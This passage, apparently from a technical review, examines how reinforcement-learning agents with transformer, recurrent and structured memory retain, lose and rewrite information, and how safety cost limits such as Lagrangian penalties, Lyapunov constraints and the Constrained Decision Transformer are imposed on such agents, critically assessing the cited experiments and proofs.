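$$w_k = P w_{k-1} + \log(\text{likelihood of the new observation}),$$

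where $P$ is the matrix that does the rearranging. This is a linear update, and it reproduces the belief exactly.

When the state occasionally departs from its regular course, Zhao and colleagues weight the old evidence by $1-\delta$ and the new evidence by $\delta$:

$$w_k = (1-\delta)\,P w_{k-1} + \delta \log(\text{likelihood of the new observation}).$$

A small $\delta$ averages out sensor noise, while a larger one lets the filter respond sooner to an irregular jump. If irregular jumps have a probability of order $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is chosen well, the filter picks the wrong state at a rate of at most order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. This quantity is 0.046 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.007 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but the bound also includes an unknown constant factor that depends on the task. The exact nonlinear filter's error rate falls at the same rate as $\varepsilon$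 shrinks.

The result supports the LRU less than the paper's title suggests. When the agent's actions change the state, as they do for any mobile robot, $P$ has to change with the action, but the LRU's factors are fixed. For such tasks, the theory supports linear networks whose update depends on the input.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in RingWorld, a game with 12 positions on a ring and four beacons that give noisy hints about the agent's location. The agent moves one or two positions at a time, with a 5% chance of slipping and a 5% chance of overshooting. It should stay on two goal positions and avoid three traps. The study compared several kinds of memory but no transformer. Agents given the linear filter, built from the game's true probabilities, quickly reached high returns, though agents given the exact belief did best. Agents that had to learn a linear memory from scratch did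 worse, and a standard linear layer needed 256 hidden units to match a 12-unit version modelled on the filter. A suitable linear memory therefore exists for this game, but ordinary training did not quite find it.

The negative result of Siems and colleagues and the positive result of Zhao and colleagues don't conflict, because they cover different situations. Siems and colleagues allow highly random transitions and observations that completely rule out some states. Zhao and colleagues require nearly deterministic transitions, and their error bound also requires every observation to be possible in every state the system keeps returning to. Kaelbling and colleagues' robot, which moves the wrong way one time in ten, lies between the two, and we can't tell from either result how well a linear memory would serve it.

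Outside the nearly certain case, a nonlinear recurrent update may still be worth its slower training. In September 2026, Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tested a network that uses such an update and, like the LRU, has a hidden state of complex numbers. At each step, the network multiplies this state by a unitary matrix, which rotates it without changing its length, instead of by the LRU's shrinking factors. It then adds the new input and applies a nonlinear function.

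Bhethanabhotla and colleagues compared three versions with a GRU on seven tasks, using five runs for most of them. In RockSample, a rover has to combine repeated noisy readings to judge which rocks are worth collecting. The best version earned about twice the GRU's return on the smaller of two maps. On a simulated walking robot that senses only velocities, the version whose matrix depends on the observation did much better than the others. That fits the theory, which favors input-dependent updates, but the same version failed to learn Craftax, a survival game. The other two earned far more than the GRU in Craftax, but the researchers could not reproduce the published GRU result, so their baseline may have been too weak. They also tuned the training settings of their own networks separately for most tasks, and they did not test a transformer.

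## What happens when a task outlasts the context window?

Each GTrXL layer attends directly to the last 512 steps, and the 12 layers together can pass on information from at most 12 × 512 = 6,144 steps back. For an agent that acts 100 times a second, one layer covers about 5 seconds, and all 12 layers together reach back at most 61 seconds.

An agent is unlikely to recall information from anywhere near 6,144 steps back, because the error signal stops at the cache and training therefore does not directly reward a layer for copying a fact that only a later segment will need. In *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory*, Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues (2023) tested Transformer-XL, the design from which GTrXL takes its cache, on T-Mazes of up to 9,600 steps. It did about as well as a Decision Transformer, which has no cache. They conclude that caching alone is not enough to recall a rare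 cue over a long distance.

### What the agent does after losing a fact

When a fact has left the window and nothing has carried it forward, the network still outputs an action at every step, based on the information that remains. This can happen in ViZDoom-Two-Colors, a 3D game set in a room where an acid floor steadily drains the agent's health. A red or green pole is visible at the start, and after it disappears the agent should collect only objects of the same colour, which restore health. Episodes last up to 2,100 steps.

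In one experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues showed the pole for 45 steps and gave a Decision Transformer a 90-step window. Its return in red episodes fell by nearly half once the pole had left the window. The Decision Transformer averaged 42.3 points in green episodes and 7.2 in red ones, while a version that received the colour as an extra input scored 57.2 and 55.3, respectively. If the agent had chosen at random after losing the cue, both scores should have fallen about equally, so it seems to have mostly acted as if the pole had been green.

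A test with only green poles would have revealed much less of the problem. Similarly, a worker is so rarely behind the shelf that training strongly favors treating the aisle as clear whenever the warehouse robot has no information.

Truncation can also disrupt a network for reasons that have little to do with the lost facts. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to find one object after another in the same house, where what it saw during earlier searches helps with later ones. They let a transformer accumulate context for 6,000 steps, then kept only the latest 6,000. Success dropped sharply as soon as truncation began, although a context of that size had worked well until then. They did not renumber the positions of the remaining steps, so the position encoding may have caused part of the drop. Gupta and colleagues mention methods that language-model researchers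 have for this problem but did not apply them to the transformer.

### Time per decision

One option is to lengthen the window, but this adds comparisons to every decision. An agent that makes 100 decisions a second has 10 milliseconds for each one to read its sensors, run the network and send the command.

Gupta and colleagues measured their agents' decision time and memory use after 32,000 steps in the house. The transformer with the full history took 10.1 milliseconds per decision and used 546.5 MB of graphics memory. Memo, which replaces old steps with summaries, took 5.3 milliseconds and used 51.8 MB. On that hardware, only Memo would leave any time for the rest of the control loop.

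These figures are optimistic for a real machine. A controller has to meet its deadline even on its slowest step, and a single latency figure does not show how long that step takes. The operation counts for the two agents, 17.6 and 74.5 million, also seem to leave out the network that processes the camera images, since a vision network of that type needs billions of operations per image.

Some methods reduce the computing resources the window needs or make it easier to use, without extending it. A learned attention span gives each head an adjustable cutoff, and a small penalty on its length shortens it during training unless the older steps prove useful. If ten of GTrXL's 12 layers needed only 50 steps, the cache would shrink from 1.6 million numbers to about 390,000. A learned prior over the history instead adjusts the attention scores to favor steps at certain distances in the past. Both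 methods can keep irrelevant steps from taking up attention, but neither can reach a step beyond the maximum span.

To remember for longer, an agent has to carry something other than the raw steps.

### Memory vectors that pass between segments

RATE, the agent that Cherepanov and colleagues built, adds a small set of memory vectors to a Decision Transformer. It processes an episode in segments:

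1. It places one copy of the memory vectors before the segment and another after it.
2. Because of the causal mask, the steps of the segment can read only the copy in front, and only the copy at the end can read the steps.
3. The network's output at the end copy is a candidate for the new memory.
4. A further attention operation, the memory retention valve, produces the memory for the next segment. The old memory vectors supply the queries, and the candidates supply the keys and values.

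The valve protects old content. A long corridor contains nothing new to remember, but the memory still changes after every segment, and each change can damage the stored cue. Cherepanov and colleagues trained RATE on T-Mazes with five segments of 30 steps and tested it on longer ones. At 900 steps, it chose the right goal 90% of the time with the valve and 61% without it; guessing would give 50%. With a GRU-type gate in place of the valve, it succeeded only 55% of the time. When they swapped the roles of old and new memory in the valve, success was at chance even at the training length.

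They also offer a proof that the valve preserves part of the memory. With $m$ memory vectors, the guaranteed share after one update is

$$1 - \sqrt{2\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\right)},$$

where $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how closely the new vectors match the old ones. With two memory vectors and a perfect match, this comes to exactly zero, and with more vectors it is negative. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless there is only one memory vector, and the case for the valve rests on the experiments.

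In another experiment, Cherepanov and colleagues confirmed that the memory vectors held the cue by replacing them with random noise. Success in the T-Maze fell to 50%, but the agent still walked down the corridor to the junction. An observer could not have detected the memory loss from its behaviour before the turn.

After training on mazes of up to 900 steps, RATE solved mazes of every length it had trained on and still did well at 9,600 steps. An LSTM that learned from the same kind of recordings fell to chance when it trained on mazes of 600 steps or more, but LSTMs that trained on mazes of 150 steps or fewer generalised well to longer ones. LSTMs could evidently remember the cue through longer mazes than they could learn from, which again suggests that training limits recurrent memory more than storage does.

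### A separate store in every layer

RATE's memory passes through the same layers as everything else. In *ELMUR*, Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025) give each layer its own set of memory slots, each with a record of when it last changed. While the network processes a segment, the steps attend to one another and then to the slots. Afterwards the slots attend to the steps, which produces a candidate for new content. Only one slot changes per segment. The network fills empty slots first, and when none are left it updates the slot that has gone longest without a change:

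$$m_{\text{new}} = \lambda u + (1-\lambda)\, m_{\text{old}},$$

where $u$ is the candidate and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

After $k$ such updates, the original content has a weight of $(1-\lambda)^k$. With $M$ slots and segments of $L$ steps, each slot changes once every $ML$ steps, so the content loses half its weight after

$$ML \cdot \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

steps. The listed settings for the T-Maze are two slots, segments of 10 steps and $\lambda = 0.05$, which gives a half-life of about 270 steps.

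But after training with three segments of 10 steps, ELMUR chose the right goal every time in corridors of up to a million steps. Each slot goes through about 50,000 updates in the longest corridor, and $0.95^{50{,}000}$ is about $10^{-1114}$, so effectively nothing of the original trace can remain. Cherepanov and colleagues call the formula a conservative lower bound. A likely explanation is that the candidate $u$ starts from the slot's old content, so each update can copy the cue along with new content. ELMUR would then work like a recurrent network that updates once per segment, and the cue would survive because the corridor contains nothing to displace it.

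The error signal does not cross from one segment to the next. If the code follows the paper's description, training can improve how the network reads a slot but cannot directly adjust the weights that write to it. This may be enough to hold a single bit, as it was for the frozen recurrent networks of Wang, He and Jin.

ELMUR did worse when there was more to remember. In RememberColor, a simulated robot arm sees a coloured cube and, after a delay, has to pick the same colour from several cubes. ELMUR succeeded in 89% of cases with three colours, 19% with five and 23% with nine. Cherepanov and colleagues describe this performance as stable, but with five colours it is no better than picking at random. ELMUR still had the best score on 21 of the 23 robot tasks in the benchmark. When the task was to return a cube to its original place, ELMUR succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 42% for the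 next-best agent.

On the three-colour task, ELMUR was almost perfect when it had at least as many slots as there were segments, which is enough that it never has to overwrite anything. With fewer slots, accuracy dropped sharply. A designer who knows how long a task lasts can provide enough slots, but on an open-ended task they eventually run out.

Cherepanov and colleagues used a separate network to read the cube's colour from ELMUR's slots with almost perfect accuracy. They included only episodes in which ELMUR succeeded, so we can't tell whether the method would reveal a memory that was about to fail.

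On the 48 tasks of POPGym, ELMUR and RATE learned by imitating recordings of a GRU agent that had learned by acting. Their returns summed to 10.4 and 9.5, compared with 9.0 for an LSTM also trained by imitation and 16.5 for the GRU agent. The three imitators' totals differ by at most 1.4, much less than the 6.1 or more that each lost by imitating.

### Learned summaries

Memo, which learns by acting, compresses the latest segment into 32 summary vectors every 256 steps and drops the original steps. It can then attend to all the summaries so far and to the steps since the last one. The summary vectors still accumulate, but eight times more slowly than the steps would, reaching 4,000 after 32,000 steps.

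Memo keeps each summary directly accessible, so the error signal from a late decision can reach it directly. Gupta and colleagues tested whether this matters by building a version that carries forward only the newest summaries, much as RATE does with its memory. On the house task, this version's success rate was about 5% lower than Memo's, even with twice as many summary vectors per segment. In a long T-Maze, it took ten times as long as Memo to first reach a perfect average, and it never held that average for three checkpoints in a row.

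They also tried training the network on shorter histories first, then cutting off the error signal after two segments. This worked much worse than letting the signal reach every segment. GTrXL similarly cuts the signal at its cache, so its cached vectors may be poorer memories than they could be.

The main test ran for 32,000 steps, after training on 4,096. Memo's success rate was 7.5% higher on average than the full-history transformer's, and its routes were slightly more efficient. Both agents improved at finding objects until about 10,000 steps and then got worse, the full-history transformer more so. Each result covers ten runs. Success levelled off at around 60%, far below what a dependable robot would need.

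Memo does not always cope better with long histories than a full transformer. When Gupta and colleagues continued training on 16,384 steps, Memo still had the higher peak, but its performance began to decline slightly at about 1.5 times the new training length. The full transformer held steady to at least twice that length. Memo's results also depend on summary size. Summaries of 32 vectors per segment worked best, and 64 did worse than 16. Gupta and colleagues think the larger summaries overfit to the training length.

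Memo's summaries are so compact that it can discard the oldest ones and still cover a long stretch. With room for only 1,024 vectors, enough for roughly the last 6,000 steps, it performed as well as with its full memory and sometimes better. The transformer described earlier had the same 6,000 steps in raw form but failed when truncation began.

Agents based on language models face the same problem when a long task fills their context. They can summarize the older text, delete it and continue from the summary. Reinforcement learning can reward the summaries that lead to success. A person can read these summaries, unlike Memo's vectors, and check what they contain. But rewarding the model for finishing the task does little to train it to keep a warning that seldom affects the outcome.

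### Learning what to discard

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adaptive Stacking, a method in which the agent keeps a small stack of past observations instead of summaries. At each step the agent chooses both what to do in the environment and which stored observation to drop, and the same reward trains both choices. In a T-Maze, where ordinary frame stacking needs a stack as long as the corridor, Adaptive Stacking needs room for only two observations, the cue and the current one.

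With so little memory, the agent cannot tell how far along the corridor it is, because its stack is the same at every step between the cue and the junction. Its value estimate is therefore an average over those positions. It can still act optimally, because the right action is the same at each of them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use this example to show that a memory can be sufficient for choosing actions but not for predicting returns. This matters if a safety monitor relies on the agent's value estimates.

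An agent that drops the cue loses no reward until it reaches the junction, so learning what to keep requires credit assignment over the whole corridor. In Ni and colleagues' Active T-Maze, neither transformers nor LSTMs managed this at 250 steps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained on a corridor of 16 steps, where credit assignment is easy, and then tested on one of a million. This works if short versions of the task teach the agent to keep everything it will need in longer ones.

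The four methods extend memory far beyond what the agent attends to directly:

| Agent | Direct access to raw steps | Test used for the ratio | Ratio | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATE | 30 steps | T-Maze, 900 steps | 30 | Decision Transformer, at chance |
| ELMUR | 10 steps | T-Maze, 1,000,000 steps | 100,000 | RATE, Decision Transformer and others on robot tasks |
| Memo | 256 steps | Finding objects, 32,000 steps | 125 | Transformer with the full history |
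| Adaptive Stacking | 2 observations | T-Maze, 1,000,000 steps | 500,000 | Frame stacking |

RATE's ratio comes from the experiment with 30-step segments, not from its longer test, where it trained on mazes of up to 900 steps and was tested at 9,600.

The ratios are a poor guide to which memory is best. The T-Maze requires remembering one bit that never changes, and once an agent can keep that bit through an uneventful corridor, a longer corridor adds little difficulty. Memo's ratio is much smaller, but its task requires remembering where many objects are in a house, and its performance declined well before the end of the test.

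### Replacing outdated information

In all the T-Maze tests, the cue stays true until the agent uses it, but a warehouse robot's memory can become outdated. If the robot saw an empty aisle and a worker has since walked in, remembering the aisle as empty is worse than not remembering it at all. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) separately tested the ability to replace outdated memories. They describe rewriting as removing part of the old memory, encoding the new observation and combining the two.

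The Endless T-Maze joins several T-Mazes end to end. Each corridor begins with a new cue, visible for one step, which replaces all earlier ones. The agent succeeds only if it turns correctly at every junction. With only one corridor, the task is ordinary recall. In some tests all corridors have the same length, either 5 or 10 steps, and in others each corridor's length is random, with 5 or 10 steps as the maximum.

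Shchendrigin and colleagues compared an LSTM, GTrXL, an agent without memory and two designs with structured memory. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores traces that fade exponentially, and Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) strengthens or weakens the entries of a memory matrix. Each agent had ten runs per setting. Averaged over the settings, the success rates were:

| Agent | One corridor | 3, 5 or 10 corridors of equal length | 3, 5 or 10 corridors of random length |
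|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| FFM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| SHM | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| GTrXL | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| No memory | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Guessing at each junction | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only the LSTM replaced old cues reliably. Its lowest score in any setting was 0.69, for five corridors of 10 steps each. FFM did just as well when all corridors had the same length but almost always failed when the lengths were random. With equal lengths, the relevant cue is always the same number of steps back, so an agent can learn to use whatever it saw at that distance. With random lengths, it has to recognise which cue is the latest, and FFM seems not to have learned this.

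GTrXL scored 0.19 or less in 11 of the 12 settings with several corridors. In principle, attention can work without erasing old cues, as long as it gives the newest one more weight. If ten cues match the query equally well, each gets a tenth of the weight, and the agent retrieves a mixture of "left" and "right". The position encoding could prevent this by favouring recent steps.

However, these results cannot show that GTrXL is bad at rewriting, because it was also at chance with a single corridor. The cue was at most about 10 steps away, and GTrXL had four layers and a cache of 100 steps. Ni and colleagues' transformers recalled a cue over 1,500 steps. In the remaining setting, GTrXL got through ten 5-step corridors in 61% of cases but through five in only 4%. A memory limit would not make the shorter task harder, so training must have failed in many of the runs.

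The training set-ups also differed, as Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent separately and ran the agents in different software libraries. The LSTM got a much larger reward for varied actions, which encourages exploration. All the agents trained for 2 million steps, whereas GTrXL trained for billions in its original tests. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made GTrXL's training unstable. In a simple grid task with frequent rewards, GTrXL succeeded every time and the LSTM succeeded 52% of the time.

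A comparison among recurrent networks gives better evidence about what rewriting memory requires. A plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few of the tests where the numbers and lengths of corridors differed from training. A GRU did better, and the LSTM generalized best to unfamiliar lengths. Shchendrigin and colleagues credit the LSTM's forget gate, which lets the network clear old content when a new cue arrives and keep it otherwise.

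All five agents scored zero on the medium and hardest versions of the second task, Color-Cubes. Three coloured cubes stand on a 5×5 grid, and the agent has to go to three target colours in turn. Cubes it is not looking for sometimes jump to a new place. The agent sees positions and colours only when something changes. In the hardest version, it sees the new positions after a jump but not the colours, so it must work out which cube moved. A warehouse robot keeping track of crates that others move would face a similar task, but with more than three crates and no notice of most changes.

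Shchendrigin and colleagues did not test RATE, ELMUR, Memo or Adaptive Stacking. In some of these designs, what helps the memory retain a cue may also make that cue hard to replace. With ELMUR's T-Maze settings, once both slots are full, a new cue visible in only one segment enters one slot with a weight of 5%, and the other slot does not change. The network would have to learn to act on that faint trace instead of the old cue. A larger $\lambda$ would give the new cue more weight, but every irrelevant segment would also displace more of what the agent still needs.

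## Can safety constraints be imposed on an agent with transformer memory?

Training does little to make an agent remember a hazard that rarely affects its reward. One remedy is to measure harm separately from reward and set a limit that the agent must keep to even if it earns less reward. Researchers have trained several transformer agents this way, and in simulation the better ones keep their average harm below the limit. But most of these limits apply only to average harm, and the proofs behind them assume quantities that a trained network can only approximate.

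### What a limit on expected cost permits

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the agent receives a safety cost $c_t$ in addition to the reward $r_t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a limit $d$, and training looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

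Each sum runs over one episode, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes the policy might produce. If $d$ is 10, a policy that causes no collisions in nine out of every ten episodes and 100 in the other meets the limit.

The warehouse robot in the earlier example forgets a worker behind a shelf. If a worker is there in one run out of a thousand, the robot causes at most 0.001 collisions per run on average. Even a limit of 0.01 would let the robot hit the worker every time. Only a limit below 0.001 would force it to remember, and training would then have to measure collisions that happen in fewer than one run in a thousand.

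### Penalties and Lyapunov functions

The usual way to train under such a limit is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - d\Big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it, at most to zero, if the cost was below.

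The penalty increases only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent learns partly by violating it. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that the method ensures safety once the policy has converged but does not guarantee that the policies it produces during training are safe.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single limit on the whole episode with a condition at every state. They used Lyapunov functions, which engineers have long used to prove that a controlled system stays stable. Here the function $L(s)$ is an allowance for the safety cost still to come after the agent reaches state $s$. It has to satisfy

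$$c(s) + \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, L(s') \le L(s) \;\text{ at every state}, \qquad L(s_0) \le d,$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. In words, the present cost plus the average allowance at the next state must fit within the present allowance. Since the same is true at the next state and at every later one, the expected cost of the whole episode is at most $L(s_0)$, and therefore at most $d$.

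To find such a function, the method starts from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that already meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 and the baseline causes 4 collisions on average over 60 steps. That leaves 6 collisions unused, which the method can spread over the episode at $\epsilon = 0.1$ per step. Let $Q_L(s,a)$ be the number of collisions to expect if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the baseline, plus 0.1 for each step it still needs to finish. The new policy has to satisfy

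$$\sum_a \big[\pi(a|s) - \pi_B(a|s)\big]\, Q_L(s,a) \le \epsilon$$

at every state. If the baseline's average $Q_L$ at a crossing is 3.0, the new average may be at most 3.1. A robot that can choose between a crowded aisle with a $Q_L$ of 3.5 and a quiet one with 2.9 may then take the crowded aisle at most one time in three. Among the policies that satisfy the condition, the method picks the one with the best expected reward, makes it the new baseline and repeats the procedure.

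Chow and colleagues prove that their method always returns a policy that meets the limit, provided it starts from a safe baseline and has exact values for the expected costs. For large problems they propose safe DQN, which estimates those values with neural networks. Even with exact values, the condition restricts only how often the agent takes the crowded aisle, so whether it does so on any one trip is still up to chance.

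The allowances add up correctly only if $s$ contains everything relevant to what happens next. Under partial observability, the agent has to use its memory in place of $s$, so the method also assumes that the memory contains this information. If the memory no longer records the worker behind the shelf, the estimated allowance is an average over runs with and without a worker, and the robot can satisfy the condition while driving towards a certain collision.

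### A transformer agent with a Lyapunov constraint

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, combined safe DQN with GTrXL. They wanted an agent that stays safe throughout training, without a safe baseline to start from. It has four parts:

- **Encoder.** Two GTrXL layers with an adjustable attention span read the past observations, actions and costs and summarise them in a vector.
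- **Violation predictor.** An ensemble of small networks uses this vector to estimate the probability $P$ that a proposed series of actions will violate the constraint. Each network trains on its own random resample of the data. Dropout, which switches off random units, stays on after training, so repeated runs of one network also give different estimates.
- **Action selector.** It compares the possible actions by the mean and the spread (standard deviation) of these estimates.
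- **Lyapunov update.** Three further networks estimate the expected objective cost, the expected number of collisions and the remaining time. From these the algorithm computes new action probabilities under the Lyapunov condition, and a policy network learns to reproduce them.

The spread serves as a warning. Networks that trained on different samples tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The selector picks

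$$a^* = \arg\min_a \big(\lambda_e \cdot \text{mean}(P) + \lambda_v \cdot \text{spread}(P)\big),$$

where $\lambda_e$ and $\lambda_v$ are fixed weights.

The partially observed test used a 16×16 grid with eight obstacles that each moved to a random neighbouring cell at every step. The agent saw a window of 5×8 cells, about a sixth of the map, and had to reach a destination with fewer than 10 collisions. Jeddi and colleagues compared their agent with safe DQN and with Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. Their agent stayed under the limit and earned high rewards. Safe DQN stayed under it only late in training, and neither Lagrangian method ever did.

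### Why the result says little about attention

Jeddi and colleagues credit their agent's success mainly to the transformer's memory, but they did not test a version with an LSTM. Safe DQN lacks the encoder, the violation predictor and the selector, so any of the three could explain the difference between it and their agent.

Another of their tests makes the memory explanation doubtful. The agents received a picture of the entire map, a grid with fixed obstacles, so they needed no memory. The new agent still beat safe DQN, and Jeddi and colleagues again credit memory. At least in that test, the gain more likely came from something else, such as the larger network or the way the agent chose actions during training.

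The limit of 10 collisions was also lenient. The eight obstacles occupied about 3% of the 256 cells. If they were spread evenly, an agent that ignored them would hit about one on a 30-step walk from corner to corner, and would need roughly 320 steps to hit ten. To stay under the limit, an agent mostly had to reach the destination without wandering for long. Remembering where the obstacles had been would have helped little, because they kept moving at random.

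Jeddi and colleagues also plotted the attention weights in a few situations after 10,000 episodes. In one of them, the largest weights went to moving right (which would have caused a collision), moving down (towards the destination) and staying put. They conclude that the agent attends to the actions that matter. But attention weights show only which stored content the network reads, and a few selected plots can't show that the content changed what the agent did. Replacing the stored content with noise, as Cherepanov and colleagues did with RATE, would have been a better test.

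A more basic problem is that the uncertainty rule favors uncertain actions. The selector picks the action with the lowest score, and Jeddi and colleagues set $\lambda_v$ to $-2000$, so greater uncertainty lowers an action's score. Suppose $\lambda_e$ is 2000, action A has a mean of 0.05 and a spread of 0.01, and action B has a mean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.08. A then scores 80 and B scores 40, so the agent takes B, which is both riskier and less certain. With $\lambda_v$ set to $+2000$, the scores would be 120 and 360, and the agent would take A.

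The minus sign may be a misprint, or it may be deliberate, because Jeddi and colleagues want the agent to explore and expect the Lyapunov part to keep exploration safe. If it is deliberate, their name for the rule, "risk-averse", is wrong. Anyone who wants to use the rule should check the sign in what appears to be the journal version, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2023), *Memory-Augmented Lyapunov-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

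The Lyapunov part doesn't reliably keep exploration safe either. In the algorithm as printed, the agent takes the selector's action during training, not an action from the Lyapunov policy, so a guarantee for that policy doesn't cover what the agent does. The guarantee also assumes exact values. In the earlier example, the new policy could exceed the baseline by 0.1 collisions at each state, and an error of that size in $Q_L$ would use up the entire margin. The policy network adds another error because it only approximately reproduces the computed probabilities.

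### A cost budget as an input

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns from recordings. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) gave Decision Transformer the safety cost it may still incur as a second target, alongside the desired return. A user might ask for a return of 80 at a cost of at most 10. The program then subtracts each reward from the return target and each cost from the cost target as they occur.

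Because of this subtraction, the remaining budget summarizes all earlier violations in one number. The transformer therefore does not have to count them, which can be difficult with attention. It still has to store the locations of the hazards.

The return and cost targets can conflict. If the best recording with a cost of at most 10 earned 80, then no recording shows how to earn 95 at that cost, and a network asked to do so might favour the return and exceed the cost limit. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add copies of the best safe recordings to the data and label them with these impossible requests, so that the network learns to respond with the best safe behaviour. CDT also outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action.

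Liu and colleagues tested CDT on five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots have to stay inside boundaries or below a speed limit. Each step in violation added 1 to the episode's cost, and the cost limit was 10 per episode. In the table, a return of 100 equals the best recording.

| Agent | Average return | Average cost, as a multiple of the limit | Tasks with average cost below the limit |
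|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without the relabelled copies | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT with a single action as output | 86.0 | 4.55 | 0 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost target | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe recordings only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| BCQ (an offline method) with a Lagrangian penalty | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| BEAR (another offline method) with a Lagrangian penalty | 59.4 | 1.20 | 2 of 5 |

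A cost target alone did not keep the Decision Transformer within the limit, which it exceeded more than fourfold on average. The relabelled copies made a large difference. The single-action version's average is high mostly because of one task, in which it reached 17.5 times the limit.

Liu and colleagues also explain why penalty methods have trouble with recorded data. If an agent overestimates every return by the same amount, it still picks the best action. But it compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit, so even a slight underestimate can make it unsafe, and an overestimate can make it too cautious.

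CDT was below the limit on average, but its score of 0.72 still means about seven steps in violation per episode. Each task's figure is an average over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. On one drone task the average was 8.8 against a limit of 10, so individual episodes could easily have exceeded the limit. Imitating only the safe recordings roughly halved the violations but reduced the return by 12 points, which may be preferable where violations are dangerous.

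Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CDT has no rigorous safety guarantee and that zero violations are still hard to achieve. CDT also needs an immediate signal for every cost during operation. A robot that brushes against a worker without registering the contact would continue with its budget unchanged.

Later methods address some of these points. *CORMA* (2026) extends the approach to several constraints and replaces the transformer with Mamba, a linear recurrent network whose update depends on the input. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to guarantee, "at least with high probability", that policies that depend on the history are safe from learning through operation.

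### Staying within a budget while adapting

An in-context agent has to stay within its cost limit in a new environment while it is still finding out where the dangers are. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the expected cost of every episode there, including the first, to stay within that limit.

Their agent, SCARED, builds on AMAGO and trains with a penalty. A separate multiplier for each episode made training unstable, so they use one multiplier for all of them:

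$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k G_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k] - d),$$

where $G_k$ and $C_k$ are the return and cost of episode $k$. An ordinary penalty would let a very cheap episode make up for an expensive one. Here, an episode below the budget contributes zero, so it can't offset anything. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ according to the most expensive episode.

Moeini and colleagues prove that if the policy and $\lambda$ both stop changing during training, the policy is optimal and stays within the budget. They assume that such a policy exists, that the penalised problem has the same optimum as the original one, and that each round of training finds the best possible policy for the current $\lambda$. The theorem does not guarantee that a real network will reach this point. It also does not guarantee that a policy that stays within the budget in its training environments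 will do so in a new one, which is the purpose of the method.

The evidence for new environments comes from experiments. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent moves on a 9×9 grid with 25 obstacles and can see only its own position. It discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, which incurs a cost of 1, and has to avoid it from then on. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during training and near the edges in the tests. In two similar tasks, simulated robots had to navigate without distance sensors. In two more, walking robots had to stay within an unknown speed limit.

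In all five tasks, SCARED's returns rose and its costs fell from episode to episode. Larger cost budgets led to bolder behaviour and higher returns. Moeini and colleagues report that "nearly all episodes" kept to the budget, but give no exact rate in the main text. The comparison agent, Safe AD, imitates the recorded learning process of a Lagrangian algorithm. Its costs did not fall in the navigation tasks and rose on the four-legged robot. A longer context improved SCARED's performance but worsened Safe AD's, so a longer memory does not always help.

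These agents learn about hazards mostly by running into them. That is acceptable when a collision uses one point of a ten-point budget, but not when a warehouse robot could hit a worker. Moeini and colleagues say their method does not eliminate risk, and they recommend human oversight and further safety mechanisms.

SCARED can also still choose an action that is likely to exceed what is left of the budget, because the budget is just one of its inputs. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a check on each action. Several networks predict the future cost of each possible action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $Q_C^+$. With a remaining budget $B$, it multiplies the action's probability by

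$$\exp\big(-\max(0,\; Q_C^+ - B)\big)$$

and rescales the results to sum to 1. (If the actions are continuous, it applies this factor to a sample of actions from the policy.)

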